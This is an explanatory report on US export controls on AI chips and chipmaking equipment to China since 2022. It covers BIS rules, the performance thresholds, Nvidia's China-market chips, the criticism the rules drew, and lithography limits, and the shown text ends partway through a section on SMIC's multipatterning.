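# United States chip export controls on China since 2022, and the fight in Congress over loosening or tightening them

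## How chips are made, and how the United States controls their export

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted China's purchases of the advanced processors that train and run artificial intelligence, and of the machines that make those processors. These export controls forbid sending listed items abroad, or supplying listed foreign customers, without a government licence. Two administrations have tightened, rewritten and partly lifted the rules, and have traded them for Chinese concessions. In December 2026 Congress added three bills that would tighten the controls by statute to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill. Members often attach unrelated measures to this bill because it always passes.

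### The supply chain

No single company makes an AI chip, a data-centre processor such as Nvidia's H20 or H200, from start to finish. The American companies Nvidia and AMD design chips but own no factories. Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications group, designs its Ascend AI chips through its subsidiary HiSilicon. A modern chip holds tens of billions of transistors, so designers use specialised software. Cadence, Synopsys and Mentor Graphics lead the market for this software, and all three have their headquarters and most of their staff in the United States, according to *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, a 2022 analysis by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. Nvidia also benefits from CUDA, its programming software, which most AI developers already use and would have to give up if they switched to another company's chips. CSIS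 cited an estimate that Nvidia then had 95 percent of AI chip sales in China.

The designer sends the plans to a factory, or foundry. TSMC of Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced processors, including Nvidia's, and SMIC of Shanghai is the leading Chinese foundry. The industry gives each generation of manufacturing process a label in nanometres, and a lower number means smaller, more tightly packed transistors. TSMC made Nvidia's A100, an AI chip from 2020, with a 7-nanometre process that put 54.2 billion transistors on 826 square millimetres of silicon, according to Nvidia.

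AI processors sit idle unless data reaches them quickly, so AI chips use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory placed beside the processor. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all HBM, while ChangXin Memory Technologies leads China's effort to catch up.

Foundries and memory makers in turn depend on a few equipment makers: Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States, Tokyo Electron in Japan, and ASML in the Netherlands. Only ASML builds extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print finer features than the older deep ultraviolet (DUV) immersion machines. CSIS judged in 2022 that every advanced chip factory relied critically on American technology, and often on American engineers who stay on site to repair the machines. This dependence gives the US government influence over factories that it otherwise has no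 authority over.

Cloud companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google are at the end of the chain. They buy chips in bulk and rent out time on them. A company in Shanghai can rent chips in Malaysia without anyone shipping a chip to China.

### Why AI takes chips by the thousand

Training a model means adjusting billions of numbers, called weights, as it processes an enormous amount of text. Nearly all of the work is multiplication and addition, which engineers can divide among many chips. Meta reported that training its 2024 model Llama 3.1, which has 405 billion weights, took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations on up to 16,000 Nvidia H100 chips. A single Nvidia A100, running without pause at its rated peak of 312 trillion operations per second, would need nearly 3,900 years to do the same work. The chips must also constantly exchange partial results, so training speed depends on how fast the links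 between them are as well as how fast each chip is.

Running one copy of a finished model takes fewer chips than training it, but a service with millions of users runs many copies. At 16 bits, or two bytes, per weight, the Llama model fills 810 gigabytes. The larger version of the A100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so each copy needs at least eleven of them just to store the weights. The number of chips China can buy therefore matters about as much as how good each chip is.

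### The Act, the regulations and BIS

The legal basis for the controls is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which became law as part of a defence bill and has no expiry date. An earlier statute, from 1979, had lapsed, and presidents used emergency powers to keep export controls in force for most of the period from 1994 to 2018, according to *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* (2021), a guide by the Congressional Research Service, Congress's research staff.

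In the United States Code's *Export Control Reform* (2019) chapter, Congress told the President to restrict exports that would add significantly to another country's military potential, though "only after full consideration of the impact on the economy". Congress also warned that controls imposed by one country alone are generally less effective when buyers can get the item elsewhere. It required a process for judging whether a foreign substitute is good and plentiful enough to defeat a control. Whether Chinese chips are such a substitute has been in dispute ever since. Violators face civil penalties of $300,000 or twice the value of the deal, whichever is greater, and an individual who wilfully breaks the law can go to prison for up to 20 years.

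The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) implements the Act through the Export Administration Regulations. Their core is the Commerce Control List, which gives every controlled item a classification number; the most advanced AI chips fall under 3A090. An item not on the list may still need a licence if it is going to a military user or to a company the government has singled out. The regulations also count releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export.

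When an exporter applies for a licence, BIS has nine days to act on the application or refer it to other departments. State, Defense and Energy may review any application they like. Each then has 30 days to recommend approval or denial, and silence counts as no objection. If they disagree, an interdepartmental committee chair picked by the Commerce Secretary decides. A department that objects can appeal to a panel of assistant secretaries, then to a panel of the four cabinet secretaries, and finally to the President. Both panels decide by majority vote, so the other three departments can outvote Commerce. The whole process, except for a decision by the President, is supposed to take no more than 90 days. The law firm Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) records slower licensing amid heavy staff turnover and a long government shutdown.

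How restrictive a control is depends largely on its licensing policy, the standard BIS applies to licence applications. The policy may be outright denial, a presumption of denial, case-by-case review or a presumption of approval. The October 2022 chip rule carried a presumption of denial, and CSIS described it as legally a licence requirement but in practice a ban. BIS can therefore loosen or tighten a control without changing the list of controlled items. In January 2026, for example, it moved Nvidia's H200 and similar chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) estimated that this change alone would add about 100 applications a year.

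### Listed customers and goods made abroad

The Entity List names foreign organisations to which nobody may send items covered by the regulations without a licence. For years it was Washington's preferred tool against Chinese technology firms. BIS added names every 35 days on average between 2018 and 2024, according to CSIS's *Entity List Additions Cool to Their Slowest Pace Since 2008* (2026), but added none between October 2025 and late June 2026.

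A listing can be much weaker than it appears. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2022) noted that listings often presumed licenses would be denied, but the attached licensing guidance appeared to allow exports through narrow technical thresholds and case-by-case approvals. A listing also covers only the companies it names. In November 2020, Huawei sold its Honor phone business to a consortium tied to the Chinese government. BIS never listed Honor, which resumed working with American suppliers. In 2025, BIS wrote a rule to cover any firm at least half owned by listed companies, but the White House soon suspended it until November 2026 as part of a trade deal over rare earths, according to the law firm Debevoise's *U.S.-China Tensions* (2026).

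Most advanced chips, and many of the machines that make them, come from outside the United States. American export controls can apply to them in two ways. One is the de minimis rule, which covers a foreign-made product if controlled American content makes up more than a set share of its value, usually 25 percent. A foreign machine worth $100 million is covered if it contains $30 million of controlled American parts, but not if it contains $20 million. The law firm ArentFox Schiff explains that only parts that would themselves need a licence for the destination count towards the share. For some sensitive items the threshold is zero, so any controlled American content is enough.

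The foreign direct product rule instead applies based on how a product was made. A chip from a Taiwanese factory may contain no American parts, but the factory will have used American software and machines. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) claims jurisdiction over some of these goods, but only for particular combinations of item, destination and customer, which it sets out in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). Since hardly any advanced factory can do without American equipment, the rule can in principle reach almost any advanced chip in the world. Its weakness is political, because it requires companies in allied countries to obey American law in their own countries.

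### What Congress can do that BIS cannot

The Senate Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs and the House Committee on Foreign Affairs have jurisdiction over this body of law. The President must notify both committees and explain why before amending the regulations, but the Act gives neither a veto. Since 2025 BIS has also had to send Congress a yearly report on licence applications that involve listed companies. The law firm Akin Gump's *Department of Commerce Required to Annually Report Export Licensing Information to Congress* points out that the committees could already have asked for this information. The Armed Services committees in each chamber handle the defence bill, which gives the sponsors of a chip bill a second way to get it to the floor.

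Congress exempted export controls from the Administrative Procedure Act, the law that normally requires an agency to publish a draft rule, take comments and defend the result in court. BIS can therefore change its rules quickly. Its H200 rule took effect on 15 January 2026, the day it was published, and a later rule could reverse it just as fast. A statute binds BIS until Congress passes another one, which takes a majority in both chambers and the President's signature, or two-thirds of each chamber to override a veto. But chips improve every year, so a performance limit that legislators write into law will become outdated unless they also give someone the power to update it.

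The law already limits BIS in some ways. The Act forbids any fee for considering a licence application, and the Constitution forbids taxes on exports. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) raised both provisions after the administration arranged to take 15 percent of the proceeds from certain chip sales to China.

### Measuring a chip

To control "advanced" chips BIS needs a definition that an exporter can check against a datasheet. Its main yardstick is total processing performance (TPP), for which the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) gives this formula:

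TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the peak number of multiply-accumulate steps the chip can perform each second, in trillions. Each step multiplies two numbers and adds a third. The industry counts this as two operations, so the formula includes a 2, and 2 × MacTOPS is the speed printed on the datasheet. The bit length is the size of the numbers being multiplied. If a chip has several processing units, the exporter applies the formula to each and adds the results.

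Nvidia rates the A100 at 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which is 156 trillion multiply-accumulate steps:

TPP = 2 × 156 × 16 = 4,992

At 8 bits the A100 runs twice as fast, at 624 trillion operations per second, and 624 × 8 is again 4,992. Multiplying by bit length keeps a chip from scoring higher merely because it works with shorter numbers. If the results differ between bit lengths, BIS uses the highest. Nvidia also advertises 624 trillion operations per second at 16 bits for "sparse" data, where the chip skips zeros. BIS disregards that figure, which would have doubled the A100's score.

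The companion measure is performance density:

Performance density = TPP ÷ chip area in square millimetres

The A100's performance density is its TPP of 4,992 divided by its die area of 826 square millimetres, or about 6.04. The area includes only silicon made with modern three-dimensional transistors, which on a 7-nanometre chip is all of it. Without a density limit, a designer could stay under a TPP limit by selling more chips that are smaller but still powerful for their size. The A100 is just above the main control line, which BIS has set at a TPP of 4,800, or a density of 5.92 for chips with a TPP of at least 1,600.

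Neither number reflects memory speed or the links between chips, so a chip can score low on both and still run models very well. This is why BIS added a separate limit on memory bandwidth to its H200 rule.

### Before October 2022

For decades American policy aimed to keep China about two generations behind in chipmaking while allowing sales of nearly everything older. American exports of chipmaking equipment to China rose from $1.4 billion in 2014 to $6.8 billion in 2021, according to the Congressional Research Service. Licences to release controlled technology to Chinese nationals were also easy to get; BIS denied three of 482 applications in 2020.

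When Washington did block chip sales, it blocked them to particular customers. In 2015 the Obama administration stopped Intel from selling its high-end Xeon processors to Chinese military supercomputing centres, including the National University of Defense Technology. The university kept building world-class supercomputers with the banned chips, which it bought through shell companies. CSIS treats the episode as the main evidence that the United States could not sell chips to Chinese companies and also keep them from the Chinese military.

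The case of ZTE, a Chinese maker of telecommunications equipment, showed how much damage a cut-off could do. ZTE admitted in 2017 to illegally shipping American goods to Iran. In April 2018 BIS found that the company had lied about disciplining the staff involved, and barred it from buying American products for seven years. ZTE halted its main operations within weeks. President Trump intervened after President Xi Jinping appealed to him, and BIS lifted the ban that July in return for a $1 billion fine and new management. This was an early sign that a president might bargain with export controls.

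Huawei was harder to cut off. BIS put it on the Entity List in May 2019, but TSMC could still make HiSilicon's chips in Taiwan because they contained too little American content to fall under the de minimis rule. So in May 2020 BIS extended the foreign direct product rule to chips that any factory made for Huawei with American technology, software or equipment. TSMC stopped its shipments that September. CSIS says the measure devastated HiSilicon and forced it out of the market for several years. In 2022, officials applied the same method to China as a whole.

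The United States used diplomacy to keep EUV lithography machines out of China. In 2018 the Dutch government licensed ASML to ship an EUV machine to a Chinese customer, which Reuters later identified as SMIC. Reuters reported in January 2020 that American officials first looked for a way to block the sale themselves, but found that American parts made up less than 25 percent of the machine's value. They lobbied the Dutch government instead. It let the licence lapse in 2019, and ASML has never delivered an EUV machine to China.

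BIS listed SMIC itself in December 2020, but its licensing guidance restricted technology for processes below 10 nanometres and left production at 14 nanometres and older largely open. Between November 2020 and April 2021, BIS reportedly licensed more than $100 billion of exports to Huawei and SMIC, although a licence sets only a ceiling and actual sales may have been far smaller. In July 2022 the Canadian firm TechInsights took apart a bitcoin-mining chip and found that SMIC had made it with a 7-nanometre process, without EUV. The 10-nanometre threshold had been based on the assumption that a factory limited to older machines would keep making older chips.

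## The first rules, October 2022 and October 2023

By the time SMIC got past the 10-nanometre threshold, the Biden administration was giving up the policy behind it. In September 2022, three weeks before the new rules came out, President Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said that the United States had long used a "sliding scale", which required it to stay only a couple of generations ahead (*Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, 2022). For advanced logic and memory chips, he said, it now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible".

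A government that wants to stay two generations ahead can raise its limits on chip performance as its own chips improve and keep selling the older ones, while one that wants the largest possible lead leaves the limits where they are. CSIS reported in October 2022 that officials meant to hold the limits constant so that the gap would widen every year. Sullivan also drew on that year's controls against Russia, which he said had forced it to use chips from dishwashers in military equipment. He concluded that export controls could wear down an adversary's forces as well as deny them new technology.

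Sullivan called the approach "small yard, high fence". The yard holds the few technologies that matter most for military power, the fence is the strict controls around them, and trade in everything else continues. He had given the reasoning in his September speech: perhaps 80 percent of America's success would depend on 20 percent of technologies, with computing among them. CSIS noted that the banned chips met only a small share of demand in 2022. But because chips improve, a fixed limit covers more of the market each year, which widens the yard.

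The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) made the military case for the controls in the rule itself, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). BIS wrote that China was using advanced computing to design nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles, speed up military planning and track its own citizens. The Chinese government was also removing the barriers between commercial research and the armed forces, under a policy called military-civil fusion. An American seller could no longer tell which customers were civilian, so BIS stopped relying on the distinction and restricted sales to the whole country.

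### The rule of 7 October 2022

The rule created the classification 3A090 for chips that met two conditions. First, the chip's speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the operation, had to come to 4,800 or more. BIS gave the example of 300 trillion operations per second at 16 bits. This measure was an early form of total processing performance (TPP) and gives the same numbers for the chips discussed here. Second, the chip had to be able to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more, counting both directions and excluding traffic to memory. The A100 only just met both conditions, with a score of 4,992 and links of exactly 600 gigabytes per second.

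BIS included link speed to separate data-centre chips, which work in large groups, from the rest. CSIS explained that the link-speed condition left China free to buy powerful chips that work alone, such as those in games consoles. The rule also covered chips that were "programmable" to reach 600 gigabytes per second, so a manufacturer could not avoid it by limiting a chip's speed with a software lock that the customer might undo.

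BIS used the foreign direct product rule to apply the same limits to foreign factories, requiring a licence for any chip above the threshold that they made for China with American technology. A Chinese company that had designed such a chip with American software also needed a licence to send the design out of China, so it could not simply hire TSMC to make the chip. The restrictions went further for 28 organisations already on the Entity List, and CSIS read them as barring foreign factories from making any chips for these customers. The 28 included the National University of Defense Technology, seven national supercomputing centres and the surveillance companies SenseTime, Megvii and Dahua.

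A separate rule required a licence for many chips below the threshold if the seller knew they would go into a Chinese supercomputer. BIS defined a supercomputer as a system with at least 100 petaflops of computing power at 64 bits, or 200 at 32 bits, within 41,600 cubic feet, about the volume of a hall 20 metres square and three metres high. A petaflop is a thousand trillion operations per second. At Nvidia's peak ratings, about 5,100 A100s would reach the 64-bit figure. The size limit kept the definition from covering computers scattered across a large site.

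BIS also restricted supplies to Chinese factories, whoever owned them, that made any of the following:

- logic chips, which do the computing, with three-dimensional transistors or a process of 16/14 nanometres or smaller;
- DRAM, the short-term memory in computers, with a half-pitch of 18 nanometres or less (half the distance between repeated features on the chip);
- NAND, the long-term storage in phones and data centres, with 128 or more layers of memory cells.

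Suppliers to these factories needed a licence for anything under American jurisdiction, however ordinary, if they knew it would help develop or make chips there. If a supplier did not know what a factory made, it still needed a licence for chipmaking equipment, materials, software and technology. BIS would normally deny licences for Chinese-owned factories, but promised case-by-case review for those whose owners were based in the United States or a friendly country. This mattered most to South Korean companies, which had invested heavily in Chinese factories. SMIC had only just begun mass production at 14 nanometres, eight years after Intel. CSIS concluded that Washington was trying to shut down that production line and the most advanced factories of Yangtze Memory Technologies, China's main NAND maker.

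The last part of the rule required US persons, meaning American citizens, permanent residents and companies, to get a licence before helping these factories make advanced chips, even with goods otherwise outside American jurisdiction. An American engineer, for example, needed a licence to service a Japanese machine in such a factory, even if the machine had no American parts. BIS relied on the Export Control Reform Act, which lets it control what US persons do in a few fields, mainly nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, missiles and foreign military intelligence. It argued that advanced chips could contribute to such weapons, and that this was enough to require a licence even when nobody knew where a particular chip would end up.

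The rule's equipment controls took effect immediately, its restrictions on US persons on 12 October, and its chip and supercomputer controls on 21 October. To protect supply chains, BIS let foreign companies continue assembling and testing controlled chips in China until April 2023 if the chips were for customers outside China. BIS expected the rule to generate about 1,700 more licence applications a year, 1,600 of them because of the controls on chips and the computers that contained them.

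### The A800 and the H800

3A090 covered only chips that met both conditions, so Nvidia could avoid it by designing chips that failed one. According to the Congressional Research Service, Nvidia made versions of the A100 and its successor, the H100, for the Chinese market, called the A800 and the H800, and set their links at 400 gigabytes per second. It left their 16-bit computing power unchanged, and the H800's score was more than three times the limit.

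The effect of the slower links depended on how often the chips had to wait for one another. If a cluster of A100s spends a tenth of its time moving data over these links, cutting their speed from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second makes that part of the job take 50 percent longer and the whole job 5 percent longer. The H100's links run at 900 gigabytes per second, so the same rough calculation gives a slowdown of about 12 percent for the H800. Engineers can reduce the loss by having the chips compute while data is in transit. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, used the H800 for its language model.

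Nvidia broke no rule by selling the A800 and H800 to China, because neither chip fit the definition BIS had published of the chips it wanted to keep from the country.

### The rule of 17 October 2023

A year later, BIS rewrote the definition. The new rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2023), explains that the agency had learned of other chips with "nearly comparable AI model training capability" to those already controlled. BIS dropped the link-speed condition, so computing power alone could bring a chip under control. It kept the 4,800 limit, restated it as total processing performance (TPP), and added a limit on performance density, which is TPP divided by chip area. A press release, *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2023), says the density limit was meant to "preempt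 future workarounds".

The workaround they had in mind was to use more, smaller chips. If Nvidia cut the A100 in half, each half would have a TPP of 2,496, far below 4,800, and two of them would do the work of the original. But each would have half the area as well as half the TPP, so its density would still be 6.04, and the new rule would still restrict it. If Nvidia cut the chip into quarters, each with a TPP of 1,248, it could sell them freely, because BIS ignores density when TPP is below 1,600.

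For data-centre chips going to China, the new rule had three levels:

| Level | TPP and performance density | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Upper | TPP of 4,800 or more; or TPP of 1,600 or more with density of 5.92 or more | Licence required, presumption of denial |
| Middle | TPP from 2,400 to below 4,800 with density from 1.6 to below 5.92; or TPP of 1,600 or more with density from 3.2 to below 5.92 | Seller notifies BIS and waits 25 days |
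| Lower | Anything less | No licence under 3A090 |

The middle level was new. During the 25 days, BIS and other departments would decide whether the sale could go ahead or needed a licence. Sales to military users were not eligible. The rules were looser for consumer chips. A chip not designed or marketed for data centres was exempt if its TPP was below 4,800, and needed only a notification above that. Officials wanted to avoid a fixed limit that would restrict more and more gaming chips as they improved.

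The next table applies both rules to five Nvidia chips. The TPP figures come from Nvidia's 16-bit ratings for the fastest version of each chip. The die areas are 826 square millimetres for the A100 and A800 and 814 for the other three.

| Chip | TPP | Links (gigabytes per second) | Performance density | October 2022 rule | October 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 6.04 | Licence | Licence |
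| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 6.04 | Free | Licence |
| H100 | about 15,800 | 900 | about 19.4 | Licence | Licence |
| H800 | about 15,800 | 400 | about 19.4 | Free | Licence |
| H20 | about 2,370 | 900 | about 2.9 | Free | Free |

The rule also closed a gap that CSIS had pointed out in October 2022. The first rule applied to anyone operating in China, including American companies, but left Chinese companies free to buy the same chips for data centres in India or elsewhere. BIS now required a licence for sales anywhere in the world to a company whose headquarters or ultimate parent was in China or another country under an American arms embargo. It extended the presumption of denial to all 22 embargoed countries and Macau. It required licences for other countries too, including Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Vietnam, but presumed approval, mainly so that officials could see where the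 chips went. BIS also put two Chinese chip designers, Biren and Moore Threads, and their subsidiaries on the Entity List.

Hanna Dohmen and Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology called their analysis of the new controls *A Bigger Yard, A Higher Fence*. The title was fair, because in a year the controls had spread from one country to dozens, and from a narrow class of fast chips with high-speed links to other chips to nearly any data-centre chip with about half the A100's computing power or more.

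### The H20

The new rule took effect on 17 November 2023. That same month Nvidia announced three more chips for China, the H20, L20 and L2. The H20 was the most powerful, and its design follows the new limits closely. Nvidia rates it at about 148 trillion operations per second at 16 bits:

TPP = 148 × 16 = 2,368

This is 32 points short of 2,400, where the middle level begins. In practice, a chip made from a single piece of silicon had to score below 2,400 to avoid notification. The largest piece a lithography machine can print in one exposure is about 858 square millimetres, and even on that area a TPP of 2,400 gives a density of 2.8, well above the 1.6 at which notification starts.

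The H20 also had to stay below a density of 3.2, because its TPP was above 1,600. With a TPP of nearly 2,400, it needed an area of more than about 750 square millimetres (2,400 ÷ 3.2). Designers normally want as much computing power as they can get from each square millimetre, but Nvidia needed a large chip with relatively little computing power for its size. The H20 is Nvidia's existing H100 with fewer working cores on the same 814 square millimetres, which gives a density of 2.91.

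The H20 has only 15 percent of the H100's raw computing power, so it was a far worse substitute than the H800 for training large models. But the rule did not measure memory speed, and BIS had dropped its condition on link speed, so Nvidia gave the H20 the full 900 gigabytes per second of link speed and memory that delivers 4 terabytes per second, against the H100's 3.35. Much of the time needed to run a finished model goes to fetching its weights from memory, so the H20 was well suited to that work. BIS had written the 2023 limits with training in mind, and did not restrict the H20 until 2025.

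### Early criticism and the replies

News emerged at the start of September 2022 that the Commerce Department had sent letters to Nvidia and AMD stopping sales of their best AI chips to China. The earliest critics, who had not yet seen the October rule, argued that this would help Chinese chip designers. They pointed out that these designers could not win customers because their chips were worse, and could not improve their chips without customers. Removing Nvidia from the market would give them those customers. CSIS accepted the reasoning but answered that the October rule dealt with the problem. Chinese designers might now find buyers, but they could not have advanced chips made abroad, and Chinese factories could not get the machines to make them at home.

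That answer works only if other countries also refuse to sell the machines, and the United States issued the October rule alone. CSIS called it "fundamentally unilateral" and said Europe, Japan and South Korea had to join. One commenter on the rule asked BIS to allow civilian sales wherever a foreign supplier offered an equally good product. BIS promised only to keep the matter under review. It also said it would submit the controls to the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 countries that coordinates export controls. This could achieve little, because the group decides by consensus and Russia is a member. Direct talks with the Netherlands and Japan, the other main sources of chipmaking equipment, achieved more.

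Others thought the rule came too late. China had expected it, and CSIS reported that Chinese companies had been buying far more equipment than their markets required. BIS cited the same buying to defend acting quickly. It told commenters that a six-month delay would have given companies time to adjust, but would also have let Chinese buyers stock up on machines and supercomputer parts. Neither side had good figures for the stockpile, and CSIS admitted that the effects of the stockpiling were unclear.

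Another objection was that the controls missed their target, because Chinese weapons mostly run on older chips that China can make itself. BIS partly agreed, but replied that hypersonic missiles, and the supercomputers that help design nuclear and other advanced weapons, do need the best chips. The case for the rule therefore depended less on the chips inside missiles than on what China's armed forces could do with large computers and AI, which was much harder to measure in 2022.

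BIS received 43 sets of comments on the first rule, many about its breadth and complexity. A member of Congress passed on a constituent's warning that the rule would exclude basic American products and that Chinese ones would replace them. Another commenter doubted that more than a small group of specialists could understand the rule, and predicted that cautious firms would stop legal sales as well. BIS disagreed, but simplified the chip definition anyway. It argued that focused controls can be more complex than broad ones, and a ban on all chips would indeed be simpler to write. The second rule was complex enough that BIS itself misdescribed it, telling one commenter that it was keeping the link-speed condition when the new text of 3A090 had removed it.

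Some commenters feared that the restrictions on US persons would lead employers abroad to discriminate against Americans. Another expected engineers to give up their citizenship, work for Chinese chipmakers and later return to the United States through their American spouses. BIS replied that it had no authority over immigration, but warned such people not to assume that they could come back. In 2023 it clarified that the restrictions did not cover clerical staff or people who only carried out others' decisions.

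BIS said it had aimed the controls at "key gateway items" that China needed and did not make. It acknowledged that the controls might give Chinese suppliers an opening, and asked the public for evidence of what those suppliers could produce. It refused a commenter's request to narrow the foreign direct product rule, despite the commenter's warning that foreign manufacturers would redesign their products to avoid American parts. CSIS, which supported the policy, was more worried about enforcement. Smuggling had become far more profitable, while most of the recent increase in BIS's budget was for unrelated work, such as controlling exports of small firearms.

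### The trouble with thresholds

When a rule sets a published limit, companies can design products to stay within it. Nvidia built the A800 and H800 for the first rule and the H20 for the second. Buyers can also adjust to a limit. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Chinese DRAM maker ChangXin Memory Technologies reportedly recalculated the dimensions of its chips so that they fell outside the 18-nanometre limit. If the new figures were accepted, its suppliers could keep shipping the same products.

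BIS could make the rules less precise, but exporters had already complained about the parts that were vague. The 2022 rule based a chip's score on its "operations" without defining the word, and companies said they could not calculate their chips' scores. Others could not tell when a listed company counted as a party to a sale. BIS replied that this depended on the facts of each case and suggested that they write in to ask. A chip takes years and a lot of money to develop, so a manufacturer can hardly begin without knowing whether it will be able to sell it.

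The letters to Nvidia and AMD were an extreme use of BIS's power to tell a single company that a particular sale needs a licence, without first publishing a general rule. Other companies cannot design products around a limit they have not seen, but they also cannot plan for it. The letters also hurt Nvidia's share price. CSIS wrote that for a month investors saw only the blocked sales, not the measures against Chinese chipmakers that followed in October.

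The 2023 notification level was an attempt at a compromise. It covered a range of chips just below the ban and let BIS judge them sale by sale, so BIS would still learn of a chip designed to fall just under the upper limit. But BIS had also published the range's lower limit, and Nvidia designed the H20 to fall below it.

The remaining option is to move the limits whenever a new product appears, as BIS did with the A800 and H800. Chinese customers had about a year to buy the A800 before it came under control. They could also buy ahead because, as the Congressional Research Service points out, BIS takes time to write a rule and companies often see it coming. China had prepared for this as well. When its regulators approved an Nvidia takeover in 2020, they required the company to let Chinese customers buy a year's supply of its processors at once.

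## Why chipmaking equipment matters, and the rules of 2023 and 2024

The United States has to control chipmaking machines to restrict China's own chip production, because limits on chip sales only restrict what China can buy. An exported AI chip adds to China's computing power once, and better chips overtake it within a few years. A chipmaking machine adds chips for as long as a factory can keep it running. Suppose new equipment lets a factory process 1,000 more silicon wafers a month. A standard 300-millimetre wafer has room for about 60 chips the size of Nvidia's H100. If half of them work, the factory gains 30,000 chips a month, or 360,000 a year, and no foreign government decides who gets them.

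Chipmaking machines also keep buyers dependent on the seller, because a lithography machine, unlike an Nvidia chip, needs spare parts and visiting engineers throughout its life. Making one chip takes more than a hundred different machines, according to *Selling the Forges of the Future*, an October 2025 report by the House Select Committee on the CCP, a bipartisan committee that studies competition with the Chinese Communist Party. A government that controls one indispensable type of machine can therefore hold up a whole production line.

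Equipment makes up 70 to 80 percent of the investment in an advanced chip factory, according to *Protecting the Foundation* (McGuire, 2025), written testimony for a House hearing that November. Chris McGuire worked on export controls at the White House and the State Department before joining the Council on Foreign Relations. He called equipment controls America's "single most decisive leverage point", because limits on chip exports matter only while China cannot make such chips itself.

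### The machines and their makers

A factory builds a chip one patterned layer at a time. A deposition machine lays down a thin film, and another machine coats it with a light-sensitive chemical called resist. A lithography machine projects the circuit pattern onto the resist from a mask, a plate with an enlarged copy of the pattern. A developer washes away the resist that the light has altered, and an etching machine cuts into the film underneath with ionised gas. Inspection machines then measure the result and look for defects. The factory repeats this cycle dozens of times, and the layers must line up to within a few nanometres.

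Five companies sell 80 to 85 percent of the equipment. The committee based this range on their combined 2024 revenue of $97.5 billion and an industry estimate of $117.1 billion for the whole market. ASML has about 83 percent of the lithography market. Its Japanese competitors, Nikon and Canon, sell mainly older types, though Nikon also makes immersion machines. Of the other four large companies, Lam Research specialises in etching, deposition and cleaning. Tokyo Electron competes with Lam in all three and also makes the machines that coat and develop resist. Applied Materials sells almost everything except lithography, and KLA concentrates on inspection. Chinese toolmakers had 3.2 percent of the world market in 2023, up from 1.3 percent in 2020, and 14 percent of their home market, up from 6 percent.

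### What the wavelength allows

The finest pattern that a lithography machine can print in one exposure follows from a short formula:

smallest feature = k₁ × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

The feature size is the width of one line in a row of evenly spaced lines. Numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the optics can focus on the wafer. The constant k₁ covers everything else, such as mask design and resist quality. It cannot fall below 0.25 for a row of lines, and factories rarely get below about 0.28 in mass production.

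The best DUV machines use laser light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres. With air between the lens and the wafer, the numerical aperture cannot exceed 1, and in practice the maximum is 0.93. An immersion machine uses a film of water instead, which lets light reach the wafer at steeper angles and raises the numerical aperture to 1.35. EUV machines have a much smaller aperture, usually 0.33, but their light has a wavelength of only 13.5 nanometres.

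| Machine | Calculation | Smallest feature | Distance from line to line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry DUV | 0.28 × 193 ÷ 0.93 | 58 nm | 116 nm |
| Immersion DUV | 0.28 × 193 ÷ 1.35 | 40 nm | 80 nm |
| EUV | 0.28 × 13.5 ÷ 0.33 | 11 nm | 23 nm |

In practice EUV machines print features of about 13 nanometres, because factories cannot yet push k₁ as low with them.

The short wavelength also makes EUV hard to copy. Air and glass absorb the light, so the machine has to work in a vacuum and use mirrors instead of lenses. According to McGuire, it makes the light by firing a laser 50,000 times a second at falling droplets of molten tin, turning each one into a glowing plasma. If one of the mirrors were enlarged to the size of the Earth, its largest bump would be less than two centimetres high. Each machine has more than 100,000 parts. ASML depends on the German company Zeiss for its optics, and told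 investors that without Zeiss it "would effectively cease to be able to conduct our business".

### How SMIC makes 7-nanometre chips without EUV

The label "7-nanometre" is the name of a manufacturing process, not a measurement of any part of the chip. In TSMC's first process of that name, the finest wires are 40 nanometres apart, measured centre to centre. An EUV machine can print them in one exposure, but an immersion machine cannot print lines closer together than about 80 nanometres. A factory with only immersion machines must therefore build up the pattern in stages. TSMC did this for its first 7-nanometre chips, and SMIC uses similar methods.

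One way is to split the pattern between two masks. The factory prints and etches every second wire, 80 nanometres apart, then coats the wafer again and prints the missing wires in the gaps. The second exposure has to land 40 nanometres to the side of the first, and an error of a few nanometres can ruin the chip.

The other method needs less exact alignment. The factory prints a row of temporary lines, deposits a film over them, and etches the film away except on the sides of the lines. It then removes the lines, leaving two thin walls for each one, which halves the spacing. Doing this twice gives four walls per printed line and reduces a spacing of 120 nanometres to 30, about what the transistors in a 7-nanometre chip require. The factory needs further exposures to cut the resulting plain grid into a circuit.

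A layer that needs four passes through a lithography machine takes up four times as much of the machine's capacity as a layer that needs one, so a factory without EUV has to buy more DUV machines to make the same number of chips. Each pass also requires more deposition, etching and inspection, and adds another chance of a defect. If a chip had ten very fine layers and each pass spoiled 1 percent of the chips, 90 percent would survive with one pass per layer (0.99¹⁰) and 67 percent with four (0.99⁴⁰).

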